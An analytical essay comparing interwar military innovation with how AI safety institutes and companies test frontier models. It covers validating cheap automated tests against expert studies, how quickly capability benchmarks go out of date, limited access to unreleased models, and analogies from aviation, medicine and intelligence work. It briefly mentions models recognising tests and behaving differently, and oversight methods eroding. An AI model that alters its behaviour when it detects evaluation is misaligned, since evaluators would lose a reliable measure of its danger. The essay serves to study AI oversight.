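Scholars tended to classify military successes as innovation and failures as stagnation. Because the British did badly in the desert, many writers assumed that conservative generals had blocked the tank enthusiasts. Liddell Hart told the same story, which historians began to revise in the 1980s. If every case is classified this way, none can show that innovation does harm.

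Some writers had warned against this. Tuck (2023) quotes Posen's remark that neither innovation nor stability "should be valued a priori". When the Pentagon was investing in new technology to counter rivals' defences, Andrews and Macdonald (2016) warned in *Five Costs of Military Innovation* that older skills could decline as resources moved elsewhere. The US Army's atomic-age divisions of the 1950s, which Kuo's dissertation also examines, are a plausible American example of the kind Rosen could not find.

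Kuo chose cases in which innovation did harm, so they cannot show how common such harm is. That would require a list of major changes compiled without regard to how they turned out. His work does expose a gap in Rosen's explanation, because some of the conditions Rosen thinks an innovation needs to last can preserve a bad idea as well as a good one. The British tank enthusiasts had two of these conditions, a senior sponsor and a corps in which they could rise.

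### Are testing bodies in the same position?

By analogy, a testing body is at risk if its responsibilities grow faster than its staff and budget and it responds by replacing proven tests with cheaper ones it has not checked. Neither Kuo nor the other historians apply the theory to AI.

AISI fits this description only in part. Its remit has widened in some areas and narrowed in others, and its staff has grown considerably. But the amount of work has grown even where the remit has not. A single attempt at one of its cyber ranges can now use 100 million tokens, 40 times the limit AISI used for most of its cyber series. Falling token prices offset some of this increase, but the cost of experts has not fallen comparably.

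CAISI has a broader remit and a small budget, so it looks closer to the British Army of the 1920s. It publishes so little that it is unclear whether it has cut slower tests to cope.

Companies are often shorter of time than of money. OpenAI's shift towards automated tests in 2025 resembles the British pattern, although the company kept slower expert studies as a check on them. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (Lin, 2026) describes how Pentagon programme managers who want resources exaggerate what a new system will do. A safety team under pressure to meet a release date may be similarly tempted to overrate a fast test.

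### Checking a cheap test against a slow one

The 2026 laboratory trial suggests that scores on question sets can differ greatly from the results of uplift studies. Checking how well a quick test agrees with a slow one is also hard, because dangerous models are rare.

If experts have judged ten models dangerous and the automated tests flagged all ten, the tests could still be unreliable. A test that misses one dangerous model in four would catch ten in a row about 6 per cent of the time (0.75¹⁰). To be 95 per cent confident that the tests miss fewer than one in twenty, an institute would need to see them flag about 59 dangerous models without a miss, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. AISI's trends report covered only a little over 30 systems, dangerous or not.

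Testing in tiers makes this worse because experts never see the models that the automated tests missed. The institute's records will therefore show good agreement whatever the true error rate. One remedy is to give the experts a few unflagged models chosen at random, which would also keep them in practice. British gunners and infantry had to relearn their old methods during a war. An institute that stopped running uplift studies would likewise lose people who know how to recruit participants, supervise a laboratory and spot a badly run trial.

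### Why testers can't just keep the old methods

The case for automation is strong. Expert tests and uplift studies are too slow to keep up with new models and cover too few attempts to find rare behaviour. A testing body that insisted on human review of everything would leave most of the evidence unread. Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts for Anthropic in 2026. One person working 1,800 hours a year, and spending ten minutes on each transcript, would have needed about 850 years to read them.

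Older methods can also stop working on their own. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, published in May 2026, draws on 25 expert interviews and a review of research. It finds that current oversight largely works, but that its foundations are likely to erode and newer methods are not yet mature enough to make up for the loss. Some of the loss could go unnoticed, because developers do not routinely track many of the properties that oversight depends on. The artillery methods of 1918 still worked in 1942, but AI testers can't count on their old methods still working if they need to return to them.

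This is a good argument for developing new methods early, but not for giving up the old ones early. The German army also adopted tanks but, unlike the British, kept training its infantry and artillery to fight beside them. Lin recommends independent reviews and phased investment for new military technology. A testing body could apply this by running an automated test alongside the expert study it is meant to replace, on models released after the test was designed, and asking outsiders to compare the results before cutting the expert study. Running both costs more, and a stretched institute is the least likely to have the money. Ministers could fund the overlap when they add to the institute's remit.

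## How far the comparison holds

Advice from interwar armies is useful to AI testers only if the two are alike in relevant ways. The most obvious difference is the pace of change. The German army kept its combined-arms manual of 1921–23 for about ten years before rewriting it, but no AI testing body could keep its tests that long.

### How fast tests go out of date

Suppose the length of task that a model can complete doubles every *d* months, and an institute takes *T* months to revise its tests. By the time the new tests are ready, models can complete tasks that are longer by a factor of

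2^(T/d)

AISI has lowered its estimate of the doubling time for cyber tasks from eight months, which it called an upper bound, to 4.7 months. It also calculated a doubling time of about four months from METR's results on software tasks, if Claude Mythos Preview is included.

| Time to revise the tests | Doubling every 8 months | Every 4.7 months | Every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 times longer | 2.4 | 2.8 |
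| 12 months | 2.8 | 5.9 | 8 |
| 24 months | 8 | 34 | 64 |

Leaving any one model out of AISI's later estimate of the doubling time shifts it only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which would put the twelve-month growth factor between 5.3 and 7.6. METR's data could contain a less visible error. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

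METR's revisions give a realistic value for *T* of about ten months. METR released its first set of tasks in March 2025 and a replacement on 29 January 2026. The replacement had 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, but METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of them. By 8 May, it was warning that results above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment and colleagues published the next update on 20 November. For about two-thirds of the time between the replacement and that update, METR's main test could not reliably measure the best models.

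Running the tests takes much less time than writing them. METR needs at least one to two weeks to run an evaluation, and the length of task that models can complete grows by only about 8 per cent in two weeks. Most of the delay comes from designing long tasks and recruiting people to be timed on them.

An institute can design tests for models more capable than current ones, but this is expensive. If it needs ten months to build a test and wants the test to stay useful for a year after that, the longest tasks must be about 26 times as long as those that models can complete when work starts. This assumes that the length of task models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. If models can complete two-hour tasks at the start, the institute needs tasks of around 50 hours. It would have to pay several experts for more than a week each to get a human baseline for one of these tasks.

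Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such trends exaggerate progress on real work. He finds that, at an 80 per cent success rate, benchmark-based estimates of task length are 33 times what OpenAI reports for its own internal work and 41 times what Google reports. A constant gap would cancel out and not affect the table, but slower growth would affect it. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicted. But test suites consist of benchmark tasks, so the benchmark trend determines how quickly they go out of date. Naam's figures are more relevant to how quickly the danger is growing.

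Some interwar work was fast, which is the best reply to the objection about speed. The RAF worked out how to use radar in seven months of trials at Biggin Hill, and in one year the crew of the *Langley* more than tripled the number of aircraft the ship could operate. Such examples apply fairly well to AI testing, but Rosen's account of promotion is much less applicable because young pilots needed decades to reach senior command.

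### Learning while models are in use

Between the world wars, the major armed forces had no large war in which to test their ideas. AI companies see how people use their released models every day, and testers can study the same models. Rosen's account of wartime innovation might therefore fit AI testing better than his account of peacetime innovation.

The comparison holds for some kinds of test. AISI raised its token budgets and restricted agents' internet access within months, much as a force adapts during a campaign. Rosen finds that urgency and confusion limit what a service can change in wartime, and that it may not know what to measure, as in the American submarine campaign against Japan. By analogy, testers can repair a faulty cyber range in weeks without knowing how well a score on it predicts the damage a real attacker could do.

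Daily use of AI mostly provides evidence about common behaviour, but some of the worst dangers are rare. Suppose there were a 5 per cent chance each year of someone using AI to carry out a biological attack with mass casualties. The chance of three years passing without one would still be about 86 per cent (0.95³), so three years without an attack would be weak evidence of safety. Testers of biological risk are therefore still in something like peacetime. Testers of cyber risk are closer to wartime, although investigators often can't tell whether an attacker used a model.

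An article in Small Wars Journal argues that the war in Ukraine has made Rosen's distinction between peace and war obsolete. On this view, armed forces once needed peacetime to transform themselves because research was centralised and testing cycles were long, but digital technology has removed those limits. That may be true of drones, since an operator can often see within minutes whether one has hit its target. But faster communication does not help much when nobody can safely observe the result that matters, as with biological weapons.

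### Testing somebody else's models

An army could usually exercise with its own tanks, whereas an institute has to ask a company for access to an unreleased model. Even with access, a tester may not be able to publish what it learns. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research and, according to Newsroom America, found that the research might be going twice as fast. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

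Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers, which is a legitimate concern. METR was also allowed to disclose where important findings depended on the missing material. But much of that material had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement where they would most want to check it.

Interwar Germany also lacked weapons it planned to use. Murray describes how its troops covered cars with plywood to represent the tanks that the Treaty of Versailles forbade, and used motorcycles to represent aircraft.

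The German example is only a partial answer to the problem of access. The war had shown German officers roughly what a tank could do, and they mainly needed practice in coordinating tanks with other troops. An AI tester can't use a stand-in for an unreleased model, because the test is meant to find out what that model can do. But testers can practise their methods on open-weight models, which are only months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. Lack of access is therefore a serious obstacle to measuring new models but a smaller one to preparing the tests.

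Outside testers face limits on capacity as well as access. In May 2026 METR had still not published time horizons for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3, and it explained such gaps partly by its limited capacity.

### Measuring a danger without fighting it

A battle shows at least roughly whether an army's doctrine helps it defeat an opponent. AI testers are trying to measure a danger, and later events may not show whether they measured it correctly. If an institute warns a company and no harm follows, the warning may have prevented the harm, or there may never have been much danger. It is therefore harder in AI testing to tell good doctrine from bad, or useful innovations from harmful ones.

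Armed forces also employed people to take measurements, and their work is closer to that of AI safety institutes. The scientists at Fighter Command's headquarters and the controllers at Biggin Hill could learn that a method was failing without needing a victory.

Murray thinks forces innovated more coherently when they had a specific enemy in mind, and this may also apply to AI safety institutes. RAF Bomber Command and the US Army Air Corps both prepared for a generic war. According to Murray, this left both air forces unable to carry out reconnaissance or close support of troops early in the Second World War. AISI's risk modelling starts from a particular kind of attacker, which gives its testers something like a specific enemy.

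France fits this argument poorly, because it had one obvious opponent for twenty years, prepared for it in detail and lost in six weeks. Having a specific opponent probably helps only if exercises let that opponent act unexpectedly. For AI testers, this means leaving part of a test open-ended.

### Whether testers know what is coming

Murray, writing in 2002, thinks the greatest difference between the interwar period and his own time is that the First World War had shown where military technology was heading. By November 1918, combined-arms tactics, submarine warfare, strategic bombing and even carrier warfare had appeared in an early form. The only major exception he allows is airborne troops, though radar is arguably another.

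AI testers' closest equivalent to such a guide is a set of trend lines. METR found that exponential growth fits its results much better than a straight line, and it has seen no evidence of a slowdown. But even people who know these trends well can misjudge what comes next. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the best time horizon, then about five hours, would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. About five weeks later, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at around 12 hours, with a plausible range from 5.3 to 66. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative. The models AISI tested that spring also exceeded its cyber trends.

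Testers know even less about tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Two verbal ratings are too few to establish a trend, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. The gap is serious because the ability to choose good research directions could strongly affect how fast AI improves.

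Murray suggests that the years from 1872 to 1914 may be a closer parallel to the present than the interwar period. Industrial technology was transforming civilian society, armed forces had little influence over it, and nobody understood what it would mean for war. AI is similar in that private companies are developing it and its direction is unclear. But the earlier period offers little practical help, because in Murray's account armies solved many of their problems only through four years of destructive war.

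Clear signs of what is coming are also not enough to make an institution change. The Modern War Institute recounts that the British cavalry brought back the lance in 1907, two years after a war that had demonstrated the power of machine guns and artillery. Testers need a way to make people act on a trend as well as measure it.

### Weaknesses in the historical evidence

The interwar period would be an uncertain guide even if testing bodies closely resembled armies. Griffin notes that Posen tested his theory on three cases. Rosen takes most of his evidence from the United States between 1905 and 1960. Scholars have offered at least six explanations for interwar success, namely outside pressure, mavericks, careers, wargames, culture and defeat. If each is either present or absent, there are 64 possible combinations, but historians have studied only about a dozen services closely, so several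 explanations can fit the same cases.

The cases are also not independent. Germany's success in France in May 1940 was France's failure, so counting them as two pieces of evidence overstates what we can learn from the campaign. The services also watched and copied one another.

Hindsight makes the outcomes look more predictable than they were. Gerd von Rundstedt, whose army group broke through on the Meuse in 1940, had once told Guderian that a tank experiment was "all nonsense". Murray tells the story to show how uncertain the future looked at the time. But he takes it from a 1950 book about Guderian, and the story makes Guderian look unusually far-sighted.

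Many participants wrote their own history. Liddell Hart is the best-known example. John Headlam, who had opposed firing British guns from cover, wrote the *History of the Royal Artillery* for the years before 1914. According to the Modern War Institute, the book describes the method as impractical before the war but does not examine why the artillery failed to adopt it. The record of AI testing has a similar weakness, because AISI and the companies wrote most of it themselves.

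Famous successes also attract more attention than ordinary failures, and Kuo has criticised scholars for treating innovation as success by definition. Griffin describes a different bias in recent research on adaptation, much of which depends on access to armed forces that they themselves grant. He thinks armed forces are most interested in innovation when they feel unprepared, so those that see no need to change are probably underrepresented.

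These problems matter less for claims that rest on records from the time and don't depend on who won, such as the number of aircraft on the *Langley* or the interception rate at Biggin Hill. The history is therefore better evidence that a particular way of changing doctrine can work or fail than of how often it does either.

### Aviation, medicines and intelligence

Civil aviation would be a better guide to learning from accidents. In the United States, the body that investigates crashes has been independent of the regulator since 1975, and pilots and other staff have been able to report near misses confidentially to NASA since 1976. AISI, by contrast, investigated its own incident of July 2026, though it planned an outside review. Aviation also shows the risk of relying on companies to check themselves. The American regulator had delegated much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX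 to Boeing's employees before two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. But airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades, so investigators can learn from one crash and prevent the next, whereas a developer may have replaced an AI model by the time testers understand why it failed.

Medicines regulation is a more useful comparison on authority. American law has required companies to show that a new drug is safe before they sell it since 1938, after a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people, and the regulator can refuse approval. Regulators also have long experience with harms too rare for trials to detect. If none of 3,000 patients in a trial suffers a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000, so regulators keep collecting reports after approval. The comparison is weaker on speed, because trials often take years and the drug does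 not change in the meantime. It is also weaker because a model may recognise a test and behave differently, which a patient's body does not do.

Intelligence analysis is probably the closest match to AI safety testing in purpose, since analysts estimate a danger and leave the response to others. Their subjects also try to mislead them. In 1973 Israeli military intelligence assumed that Egypt would not attack until it had better aircraft and missiles, and it explained away the war preparations it saw. Israel later set up a unit to argue against the prevailing assessment, and a testing body could cheaply do the same. Analysts can also err in the other direction, as American agencies did in 2002 when they judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. The main difference favours testers, who can run the same model thousands of times under different conditions, while an analyst cannot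 rerun a foreign government's decision.

The interwar cases still have an advantage over these fields for studying how organisations change their own methods. Several military services had similar machines at about the same time but made different decisions about them, which makes it easier to separate the effect of the organisation from that of the technology. Outsiders can now make a similar comparison between AISI, CAISI and the companies' safety teams, but only where those organisations publish enough about their methods.
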